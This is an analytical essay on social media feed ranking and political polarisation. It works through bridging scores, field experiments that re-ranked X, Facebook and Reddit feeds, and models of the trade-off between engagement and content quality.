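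In 2025, X began testing a way to find posts liked by people with different perspectives, which a feed could then rank higher. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that the company asked a small number of Community Notes contributors to rate ordinary posts that had attracted early likes. They could say, for example, that a post was funny or helped to unify people on a divisive question. X wanted to use the ratings to develop an open-source algorithm for finding such posts. Social Media Today reported that the ratings would not affect a post's reach during the test, though X said they might later help to "spotlight" posts with this broad appeal. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* reported that the group of contributors was still small and randomly chosen in July 2025.

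Ratings also take time to collect. That delay is acceptable for notes, but many posts are stale within hours. The "Diverse Approval" feed of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge therefore used a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how average Republicans and Democrats would react to each post. A post needed at least 3 for both parties, and the lower of the two scores determined its priority. A post with scores of 5 and 1 would be rejected and one with 3 and 3 would pass, even though both average 3.

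The question put to raters matters too. Raters asked "Is this note helpful?" are judging a correction to a specific claim, whereas a like can mean almost anything. If a platform rewards everything that both sides like, it may fill the feed with pictures of kittens and have no effect on political hostility. Diverse Approval avoided this by exchanging posts about political or social issues only for other such posts, and by adding more if they made up less than 15 per cent of a batch.

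Community Notes gives each note one score for everybody, but a feed also has to reflect each person's interests. The simplest solution is to keep the platform's engagement score and add a bridging term to the value function.

### The three posts again

Suppose the imaginary platform from the start now also gives each of its three posts a bridging score between −1 and +1, and ranks by

score = engagement score + (bridging weight × bridging score)

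The photo has a bridging score of 0, the attack −0.8 and the fair account +0.7. These numbers are invented as well. With a bridging weight of 0.3, the order changes:

| Post | Engagement score | Bridging score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a holiday photo | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B: an attack on the other party | 0.46 | −0.8 | 0.22 |
| C: a fair account of a local dispute | 0.22 | +0.7 | 0.43 |

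The fair account now leads by a wide margin. It overtakes the attack once the bridging weight exceeds 0.16, where both posts score about 0.33. A smaller weight would not change the order of these three posts. However, the top post now has an engagement score of 0.22 instead of 0.46. Whether the platform loses that much engagement depends on how far people scroll and whether they come back the next day.

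The right bridging weight also depends on the rest of the formula. If another team doubles the weight of a reply from 10 to 20 to encourage conversation, the engagement scores become 0.30, 0.86 and 0.37. The attack then returns to first place, scoring 0.62 to the fair account's 0.58, even though the bridging term has not changed. The bridging weight would now have to be about 0.33 to put the fair account first. A platform that wants a stable amount of bridging has to retune this weight whenever it changes the others, or rescale the engagement scores first.

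The kitten problem also applies here. If the bridging score measured only approval from both sides, the holiday photo might get +0.9 instead of 0. It would then rank first, with a score of 0.47 under the original reply weight.

### Ranking by measured feelings

A platform could also make reducing affective polarisation itself a ranking objective, as Stray proposed. It would then not have to decide beforehand whether calm language, surprising posts or approval from both sides reduces hostility, but a single post's effect on polarisation is tiny and very hard to predict.

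It would be easier to use the thermometer to choose among complete rankings. The platform could assign random groups of users to bridging weights of, say, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then survey them all after a few months. It would still rank posts by their bridging scores, but would use the thermometer results to decide how much those scores count.

Even this would require answers from about 87,000 people across the five groups to detect an effect of 0.03 SD without a baseline survey. That is enough to compare the strongest setting with none. If the effects of two neighbouring weights differ by only 0.01 SD, telling them apart would take about 157,000 people in each group. A large platform could manage this occasionally, but not for every small change to the formula.

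### Testing a feed from the outside

Researchers can test most of these methods without a platform's permission by using a browser extension. When someone opens X or Facebook on a computer, the platform's servers send the browser a batch of posts, which the extension can intercept before the web page displays them. Stray and colleagues' extension sent the first 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which re-ordered, removed or added posts and returned the result. The page then displayed the new batch as if it had come from the platform.

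Adverts stayed where they were, as did videos and pictures that had no text for the classifiers to analyse. The server responded within the half-second limit more than 95 per cent of the time. Facebook delivers posts only five at a time, so the extension fetched ten to display first and then another 35 in the background.

Any delay is a problem for the experiment because people may use a slow site less, whatever it shows them. The researchers therefore sent the control group's posts through the same server with the same delay and returned them unchanged. They also introduced the delay gradually over each participant's first two weeks, before the re-ranking began, so that nobody would notice a sudden slowdown and uninstall the extension.

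A browser extension can't re-rank posts in the platforms' mobile apps, where most people do most of their scrolling. If someone reads a fifth of their posts on a computer, the extension can change at most a fifth of what they see. Changing the whole feed could then have up to five times the effect, if the effect grows in proportion to the share of posts changed, but nobody knows whether it does. Studies that use an extension can also recruit only people who use these sites on a computer.

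An extension also has to work with the batch of posts it receives, while the platform can choose from thousands of candidates. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a civil political post from the other side. The platform would have 20 such posts among 2,000 candidates, but if it sent the extension random batches of 50, about 60 per cent of them would contain none for the extension to promote. The researchers' own collections of news and surprising posts partly fill this gap, but they contain only posts from accounts the researchers thought to include.

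Creators' incentives also don't change, because nearly all of their followers still see the platform's usual ranking. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt and less polarised users tend to share less polarising posts. That is plausible, but some creators might only learn how to get good scores from the classifier.

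## What happened to partisans' feelings when feeds were re-ranked?

In two large field experiments, researchers re-ranked people's own feeds and then asked them how they felt about the other party. In both, partisans became slightly less hostile, by a degree or two on a scale of 100, though the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### Fewer or more hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues report that an earlier laboratory test by Jia and others reduced polarisation, using the same eight categories of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA) as their own study. That test used a fixed feed, which is not what people normally read, so the next step was to re-rank people's own feeds.

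In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the field experiment. They agreed to use X every day, only on a computer, and received $20 at the end. People could join only if at least 5 per cent of the posts in their feed were about politics or social issues, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days, and the browser extension then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days.

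There were two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved each AAPA post down the feed by its position multiplied by its number of AAPA factors and by ten. A post in fifth place with four factors would drop 200 places, while the median participant viewed only 94 posts a day. Jia told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, "We didn't remove anything", and explained that removal might raise concerns about censorship. For most participants, moving the posts down differed little from removing them, since the treatment group saw 91 per cent fewer AAPA posts than the control group.

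In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension added AAPA posts to the treatment group's feeds. It chose them at random from the hundred highest-scoring posts that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. The treatment group saw 23 per cent more AAPA posts than the control group.

The table shows the differences between treatment and control groups on scales from 0 to 100, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

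| Outcome | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

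Both results in the first row only just reach significance, but together they are more convincing than either alone. If AAPA posts had no effect, the chance of two separate experiments both producing a significant result in the predicted direction would be about 1 in 1,600. Participants are also unlikely to have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. About three-quarters said they had not noticed any change to their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

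The effect sizes are harder to interpret. Removing nine-tenths of the AAPA posts changed feelings about as much as adding a quarter more. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, adding posts should have cooled feelings by only about half a degree. The added posts may have been unusually powerful, because they came from the top of the scoring range and from feeds on the reader's own side. But half a degree is well within the confidence interval, so the mismatch may be due to chance.

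Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but calm and excitement did not. The survey on the day after the experiment found no significant change in any of the four. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The later question may instead have been too crude to detect a lasting effect. It asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, with five possible answers from "never" to "all the time", so a few points less anger at particular moments might not have changed anyone's answer.

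Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in *Science* in November 2025. They report no detectable difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans. This is limited evidence that the effects were equal, because only a third of the participants were Republicans. If the first experiment had the same split, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about six degrees or more between the parties, nearly three times the overall effect.

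### Did people use X less?

The preprint and the *Science* version seem to differ on whether re-ranking changed how people used X. In the 2024 preprint, neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or the rates at which they liked and reposted posts. For example, the share of posts liked was 4.15 per cent among people who saw fewer AAPA posts and 4.96 per cent in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Piccardi and colleagues reported the lack of significant change in the preprint's abstract but dropped that sentence from the final abstract. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the *Science* version, participants who saw fewer AAPA posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts.

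Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted likes and reposts. The preprint gives them as a share of the posts viewed, while the public dataset of the same title (2025) also contains each person's total likes, reposts and posts viewed. Someone who spends less time reading will give fewer likes in total even if they like the same share of posts. This would not explain why the result for time spent changed from the preprint, where it was not significant. The *Science* version should take precedence, so it is best to assume that demoting hostile posts slightly reduced use of X.

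### How far the X results reach

Outside experts mostly praised the method and cautioned against generalising. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello points out that the participants used X through a web browser and were willing to have their feed altered, and that the study took place during a short and very heated period. He adds that nobody knows how long the effects last or whether they influence voting.

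The results are compatible with the Meta experiment by Guess and colleagues, although he also thinks they appear to contradict it. A chronological feed did not measurably change polarisation in that experiment, but the Meta experiments could not rule out an effect of one or two degrees. Walter Quattrociocchi offers a more plausible reading in the same article: changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect.

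### Five new feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects last for months and whether they occur on other platforms and with other kinds of re-ranking. Stray and colleagues chose three of the five algorithms through a competition judged by experts and selected the other two themselves. They randomly assigned each participant either the platforms' normal ranking or one of the five new ones for their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level. Negative numbers mean less polarisation in one column and a worse reported experience in the other.

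| Feed | What it did | People | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that break party stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties should value | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
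| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | 6,980 | −0.027* | −0.038* |

With the 2,729 people in the control group, the numbers add up to 9,709, but Stray and colleagues give their sample as 9,386. The larger number counts everyone who kept the extension for at least a week, and the smaller one counts those who had also completed the first survey. (They give the larger number as 9,701 in one place, a trivial discrepancy that they do not explain.)

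In the main result, the polarisation index, which combines the thermometer and friendship questions, fell by 0.027 SD. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.051 SD, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees, with an interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of about 0.1. The effect on the index was similar for Democrats and for everyone else. This comparison was much more precise than the one in the X experiment, so it is better evidence that re-ranking works across party lines.

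Two of the five feeds, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had significant effects by themselves. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have enough statistical power to tell the feeds apart, so these results do not show that those two work and the other three do not. The feed that only promoted constructive posts may have had less effect because it left hostile posts near the top. That would fit the results on X, where the intervention only demoted hostile posts. However, "Add News" did not deliberately demote any posts, and it had the largest estimated effect.

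"Diverse Approval", the feed most closely based on bridging, had the smallest effect. The feed relied on a language model's guesses about approval rather than approval from actual people, so this is not a strong test of bridging-based ranking in general.

### What else changed, and what did not

Participants with the new feeds also reported more trust in people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that the feeds improved people's attitudes to those outside their own party. However, the questionnaire's scale ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so a rise of 1.7 points on that scale would mean less trust. The researchers presumably reversed the scale before the analysis, but they do not say so.

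They found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about how much the other party supports violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. These null results are not equally informative. The confidence interval for empathy runs from about −0.04 to +0.07 SD, so empathy could have improved by more than polarisation fell without the researchers detecting it. The interval for support for violence runs from about −0.015 to +0.055 SD, so a fall as large as the one in polarisation is unlikely. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that slightly warmer feelings make violence less acceptable.

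Participants judged whether five recent headlines were true and, to the researchers' surprise, those with the "Add News" feed did no better. Its designers wanted the feed to increase news knowledge, but it reduced polarisation instead, so their theory of how it works may be wrong even if the feed is useful.

### A slightly worse experience

To measure people's experience of the platforms, Stray and colleagues asked participants whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". The fall was about 0.050 SD among Democrats and 0.015 SD among everyone else.

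Stray and colleagues do not know the reason. They suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike posts that contradict their assumptions, and that the two feeds may have replaced posts users cared about. The last explanation does not fit very well, because "Add News" did not delete anything and "Diverse Approval", which did replace posts, had almost no effect on people's experience. In a blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team suggests another possible cause: the feeds never went through the rounds of user testing that a normal product would. If so, a platform could probably fix much of the problem.

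### Time on Facebook, X and Reddit

Stray and colleagues report that the five feeds together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These are small amounts, but people did not spend long on the sites to begin with, so they amount to about 7 per cent less time on Facebook, 11 per cent less on Reddit and 11 per cent more on X.

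There seems to be a mistake in these figures. In the supplement, the results for all five feeds match the results for only the two feeds built on the Perspective API, almost to the last digit. The same is true of the total number of likes, comments and other actions. Five different feeds are very unlikely to produce exactly the same averages as two of them, especially since "Diverse Approval" reduced time on X by half a minute. Averaging the separate results, weighted by the number of people with each feed, gives a different picture:

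| Platform | Reported for all five feeds | Average of the five separate results |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | −0.29 |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| X | +0.32 | +0.13 |

This average is approximate, because the feeds started on different dates and a proper analysis would weight them differently. The general pattern is the same, with less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. But the increase on X, the most striking of the three changes, may be less than half as large as reported.

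### How much weight the result can bear

Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one outcome reached the 5 per cent significance level. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The estimates imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for people's reported experience, so the statistical evidence that re-ranking worsened people's experience is stronger than the evidence that it reduced polarisation.

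That correction is arguably too harsh for polarisation. Four of the five feeds had been designed to reduce it, and a researcher who had registered it as the only outcome would not have needed any correction. Stray and colleagues are also encouraged that the estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction. However, this is weaker evidence than five independent successes, because they compared every feed with the same control group. If that group happened to become a little more hostile for other reasons, all five feeds would appear to reduce polarisation.

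The survey results also depend on fewer people than the full sample of 9,386. The researchers estimated the effects by comparing how each person's answers changed after the re-ranking began with how answers changed in the control group, so they could use only people who answered at least one later survey. About 5,000 people, or 53 per cent of the sample, did so. The last survey had 3,739 responses, whereas the plan had allowed for up to about 12,000.

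Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, so dropout probably did not bias the comparison. The rule that participants had to keep the extension for a week did not bias it either, because nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up, so the new rankings could not have influenced who met the rule. Losing participants does make the results less precise, and makes it less certain that they apply to people who would not keep such an extension for months.

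Describing the results as effects of six months of re-ranking is also a stretch. The two Perspective-based feeds started on 6 September 2024, and the other three started in early October, except on Facebook, where they started on 21 October. The final survey was in mid-January, so nobody who answered it had used a re-ranked feed for more than about four and a half months. The main estimate also includes answers from the week before the election, when three of the five feeds had been running on Facebook for only one to two weeks. Stray and colleagues argue that they measured a lasting effect because users need about three months to adjust and had that long. That is true of the January answers but not of the earlier ones, and they do not report the two separately.

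Technical problems may have made some of the feeds less effective, so their poorer results are weaker evidence that the ideas behind them were bad. The software that collected Facebook posts for "Add News" stopped working around the time of the pre-election survey. From about 12 to 28 January, a period that overlapped with the final survey, "Challenging Stereotypes" could not rate new posts and showed old ones instead.

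Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded the two Perspective-based feeds, and its staff built the classifiers and are among the paper's authors. The paper declares no competing interests, even though Google has an interest in selling or promoting such classifiers. There is little sign that Google's involvement affected the results. Other members of the team analysed the data, and the combined effect of the two feeds, −0.029 SD, was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The strongest result came from "Add News", which university researchers designed.

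### Why 2.1 and 1.5 are different things

The 1.5 degrees is how much the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed, while the 2.1 degrees on X is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. If about half of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, as it did in the polarisation index, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X.

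Nobody can calculate from the X experiment's dataset how much the gap between partisans' feelings towards their own party and the other party changed, because it records feelings towards their own party only before the experiment. If partisans cooled towards their own party as well as warming to the other, the gap would have narrowed by more than 2.1 degrees. If they warmed to everyone because their feeds were less irritating, it might not have narrowed at all.

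Effects as different as 0.7 and 2.1 degrees would not be surprising. The X participants had promised to visit the site every day, and nearly all the hostile posts disappeared from their feeds, whereas many people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hardly used the affected sites on a computer. Before the re-ranking began, half of those with recorded X use spent less than about 13 seconds a day there. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X during this period, the effect on polarisation fell to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The new feeds may have had their effect mainly through X, although the estimate is much less certain with a sample half the size.

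### "Three years" of polarisation

Both teams also convert their results into years of change. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects of their two experiments with 3 and 3.6 years of change in the United States. Stray and colleagues divide their 1.5 degrees by an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year and get two and a half years. Northeastern Global News contrasts the three years with the one week the X experiment lasted.

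This conversion shows that two degrees is a lot compared with how slowly the national average changes. It does not mean that participants went back to feeling as they did three years earlier, or that social media caused three years' worth of the rise. The national trend is a change in the whole population's feelings over decades. The X experiment measured a difference between two groups of X users on the day after it ended, and that difference might have disappeared a week later. The result also doesn't show that a second week would undo another three years.

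Converting the effects into years of change makes them sound large because the gap changes so little each year. The average gap in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was about 40 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees is less than 4 per cent of it. The effect would have to be ten times as large to bring the gap back to Americans' 1978 level of about 25 degrees.

### One-off attempts to reduce hostility

Many researchers have tried to make partisans like each other more without changing their feeds, for example through adverts, quizzes or conversations. Stray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such interventions shifted the feeling thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees. That is more than three times the effect of the new feeds, or perhaps seven times if the 5.4 degrees refers only to warmth towards the other party.

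They argue that the smaller effect is more useful because a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and keep it running, whereas the effects of one-off interventions fade. If an initial effect of 5.4 degrees halved every week, it would fall below 1.5 degrees within two weeks, and someone would have to show everyone another advert. People also have to watch an advert or agree to a conversation for it to have any effect, while a feed reaches them whenever they open the app.

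This is a good argument, but the team goes beyond the evidence in its blog post by calling the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The researchers surveyed people while their feeds were still re-ranked, so they did not measure what happens after the ranking returns to normal. They also did not show that the effect grew between November and January. People might get used to a calmer feed, in which case the effect would shrink even if the algorithm kept running.

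### Would a platform get a larger effect?

Stray and colleagues have three reasons for expecting a larger effect from a platform-wide change, and they are not equally strong.

The first is that they could not change feeds on phones, which almost certainly diluted the effect. Participants had to report doing at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. If those reports were accurate and the effect is proportional to the share of posts changed, including phones would multiply the effect by no more than about 3.3, which would narrow the thermometer gap by around five degrees. But people are not very good at estimating their screen time, so the true limit could be higher.

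Their second reason, for which they cite earlier experiments, is that less polarised people share less polarising posts. But a 0.03 SD change in feelings is likely to produce only a tiny change in what people share, and participants in the Bluesky experiment did not post less outrage when their feeds contained less of it. The researchers could soon provide better evidence from the 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the experiment, but they had not yet analysed the text when they announced their results.

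The third reason, that politicians and journalists would adapt, could matter far more than either of the other two, but an experiment on a few thousand scattered users cannot test it. The effect could plausibly be larger than 1.5 degrees, but there is no basis for saying how much larger.

A platform might also see a smaller effect than the experiment suggests. If people find the new feed slightly worse, some may move to a competitor that still ranks by engagement. Those who leave could easily be the ones who most enjoy political fights, and average hostility on the platform would then fall without anyone becoming less hostile.

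Several members of the team are now working on GreenEarth, a project to build open-source recommender software for Bluesky and other apps that use the same protocol. It would let people choose one of these feeds, or create their own, and use it for as long as they like. That could show whether people want such a feed when they aren't paid to use it. It would be less informative about polarisation, because people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility may already dislike their opponents less.

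## Must a platform give up engagement to show better content?

A platform usually has to give up a little engagement at first. In the best-documented cases, platforms that demoted clickbait or tabloid-style videos lost about half a per cent of activity in the first weeks but had a net gain within months or years. Those cases are few and mostly old, and they concern posts that disappoint the people who click on them. Nobody has shown the same recovery after demoting hostile posts.

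### When more scrolling means less value

Even when a platform's only aim is to please its users, what they engage with most may not be what they value most. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips or may wish that someone would move the bowl out of reach, but a host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it in either case.

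In their model, every user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without asking whether to stop. Otherwise the considered side decides. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- *v*, the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there;
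- *W*, the value of doing something else instead;
- *q*, the chance after each item that the user still wants more;
- *p*, the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which they call "moreishness".

On average, the user views 1/(1 − *q*) items that they want and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) that they don't. This gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

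Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform tries out increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the user scrolls almost twice as far as in the first but gets only a fifth as much value. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting, so they stop opening the app. A platform that tracks only engagement would see it grow steadily and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who quit social media "cold turkey", often after using it more than anyone else.

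A very good feed can also lead the user to view nine items on average. This happens if *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.89, but the visit is then worth 9 instead of 1. The platform therefore cannot tell from the average length of a visit which of these feeds it has built.

Moreishness is not always bad either, since enjoyable things are often hard to stop. If the value of an item rises with its moreishness (say *v* = 2 + *p*), the user is best off at a *p* of about 0.55, where a visit is worth 6.5. But engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, where a visit is worth nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until *p* reaches about 0.55.

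Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they actually spend.

The model assumes that people know roughly what a visit will be worth before they open the app. Someone who always expects to stop after five items, but keeps scrolling, could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off. Retention is a better measure of value than engagement, but it can also overstate a feed's value.

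### Creators who use both quality and tricks

Kleinberg and colleagues take the supply of content as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add creators who compete to be recommended. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as sensational headlines. Both increase engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. But quality benefits users and tricks annoy them, and users skip anything that would leave them worse off than seeing nothing. A simple version looks like this:

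engagement = quality + tricks

value to the user = quality − tricks

cost to the creator = quality + (price of tricks × tricks)

In the model, creators cannot rely on clickbait alone, because they need enough quality to make up for it. The posts with the most clickbait should therefore also tend to be better made.

It also has the stranger result that the average quality of what people consume falls as tricks become more expensive. Suppose a creator has 1 unit to spend, and users tolerate 1 unit of tricks for each unit of quality. If tricks are free, the creator spends the whole unit on quality and adds 1 unit of tricks. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the creator can buy only 0.67 units of each. With two creators, who vary their spending so that neither can predict the other, the average quality of the recommended post is 0.67 when tricks are free and 0.44 when they cost half as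 much as quality. If the platform ranked by quality alone, the average would be 0.67 whatever tricks cost.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula may improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. This is a weak basis for policy, because the result depends on users recognising tricks before they consume a post, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait works because users often can't recognise it in advance. Even when tricks take no effort, creators in the example add so many that users gain nothing overall.

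In the same model, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement if users differ enough in how many tricks they tolerate. This is because engagement ranking leads each creator to target a narrow group of users and invest little in quality, whereas quality ranking leads all of them to improve their content. But if all users are equally tolerant, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. The model shows that a platform might not face a trade-off once creators adapt, but not that this is likely.

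Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in the Twitter data of Milli and colleagues, using likes as their measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed. But likes are a form of engagement, so the result mainly confirms that anger attracts engagement.

### Are engaging posts worse?

People who argue about this trade-off often run together three questions:

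- Are the posts that get the most engagement worse than others?
- Does ranking for quality reduce engagement now?
- Does ranking for quality reduce retention later?

If a ranking formula already maximises predicted engagement, adding any other term, such as one for content quality, will reduce predicted engagement, even if engaging posts are no worse than the rest. If engaging posts are worse, the immediate loss is larger, but users may still be more likely to return to the platform.

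Most of the public evidence on all three comes from Cunningham and colleagues' survey of industry practice. Most of its experiments took place between 2012 and 2022, before platforms rebuilt their rankers around newer models, so the survey is best read as a record of earlier practice.

Many of the platform staff at their workshop had found that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively correlated. They didn't find this everywhere, but described it as a large problem where it occurred. The problem was worst for sharing, especially when posts passed through long chains of people, and for posts about politics or health. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently.

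Facebook found a similar pattern when it surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or bad for it. In 2020, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, received fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. The surveys are less independent of Facebook's other measures of misinformation than they appear, because former employees have said that the company chose this wording because the answers correlated with those measures. The result still suggests that many users disapproved of the most widely spread posts.

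The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, checked the twenty most-viewed posts that Facebook listed each quarter in 2021 and 2022. Between 60 and 80 per cent failed basic tests, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the content from someone else.

One exception is that people with Twitter's chronological feed saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts than people with the ranked feed. The likely reason is that the ranked feed penalised bad content, which probably also explains the result for untrustworthy sources in Meta's 2020 experiment.

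### Why the posts people saw can mislead

A researcher who wants to know whether engaging posts are worse might take all the posts that users saw last month and compare the two scores. This can produce a negative correlation where none exists. Suppose a platform has 400 candidate posts:

| | Good quality | Poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| Very engaging | 100 | 100 |
| Not very engaging | 100 | 100 |

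Suppose a platform has 400 posts, 200 of them very engaging and 200 less so, and half of each group is good. Engagement and quality are then unrelated. The platform ranks by both and hides the 100 posts that are neither very engaging nor good. Among the posts people see, half of the very engaging ones are good, but all of the less engaging ones are, because they had to be good to be shown. An analyst who has only these 300 posts would conclude that more engaging posts tend to be worse.

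In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) says it is unclear whether a leaked 2019 Facebook analysis, which found that low-quality posts had much higher predicted engagement, used all available posts or only those that users had seen. The workshop participants knew of this problem but still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship between engagement and quality. Their judgement rests partly on data that outsiders cannot check.

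Scoring a random sample of candidate posts before the ranker has removed any is a better method than comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one. That comparison does not solve the problem, because the ranker's scoring already includes quality terms.

Recorded engagement also partly reflects where a post appeared. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people used a simulated version of Reddit's feed of popular posts. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40 per cent, but did not significantly change people's ratings of its quality, relevance or trustworthiness. If a platform already puts good posts near the top, their position will make quality look more engaging than it is. This can hide a real trade-off between engagement and quality. The selection of posts can have the opposite effect, making a trade-off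 appear where none exists.

### What platforms lost at first and gained later

Experiments avoid both errors, but they have to test the right change. The largest recorded losses of engagement come from replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent on Facebook fell by 3 per cent after ten days in a 2018 test and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Users in a long-running chronological group at Twitter saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

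These figures show that ranking as a whole keeps people on a platform, but not how much engagement the platform gives up to show better content, because the switch also removes most of the quality terms. To measure that, a platform has to change only the quality terms.

YouTube demoted videos that it considered "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that still had the old ranking. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, in a business book by the investor John Doerr. The survey does not give the size of the eventual gain.

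In an experiment, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", which are sites built mainly to show adverts, made the biggest difference. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

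The short-term stakes in both cases were tiny compared with the loss from a chronological feed. But half a per cent is a lot to a team that has to justify each change with a test of a week or two. In Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the former Meta employee Ravi Iyer says it is hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. (He describes the Facebook result the wrong way round in that interview, but this does not affect his point.)

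Two other cases show why engagement can rise at first when a product gets worse. Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine Bing less relevant for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often. Facebook, conversely, stopped sending some users notifications that seemed irrelevant. Those users spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

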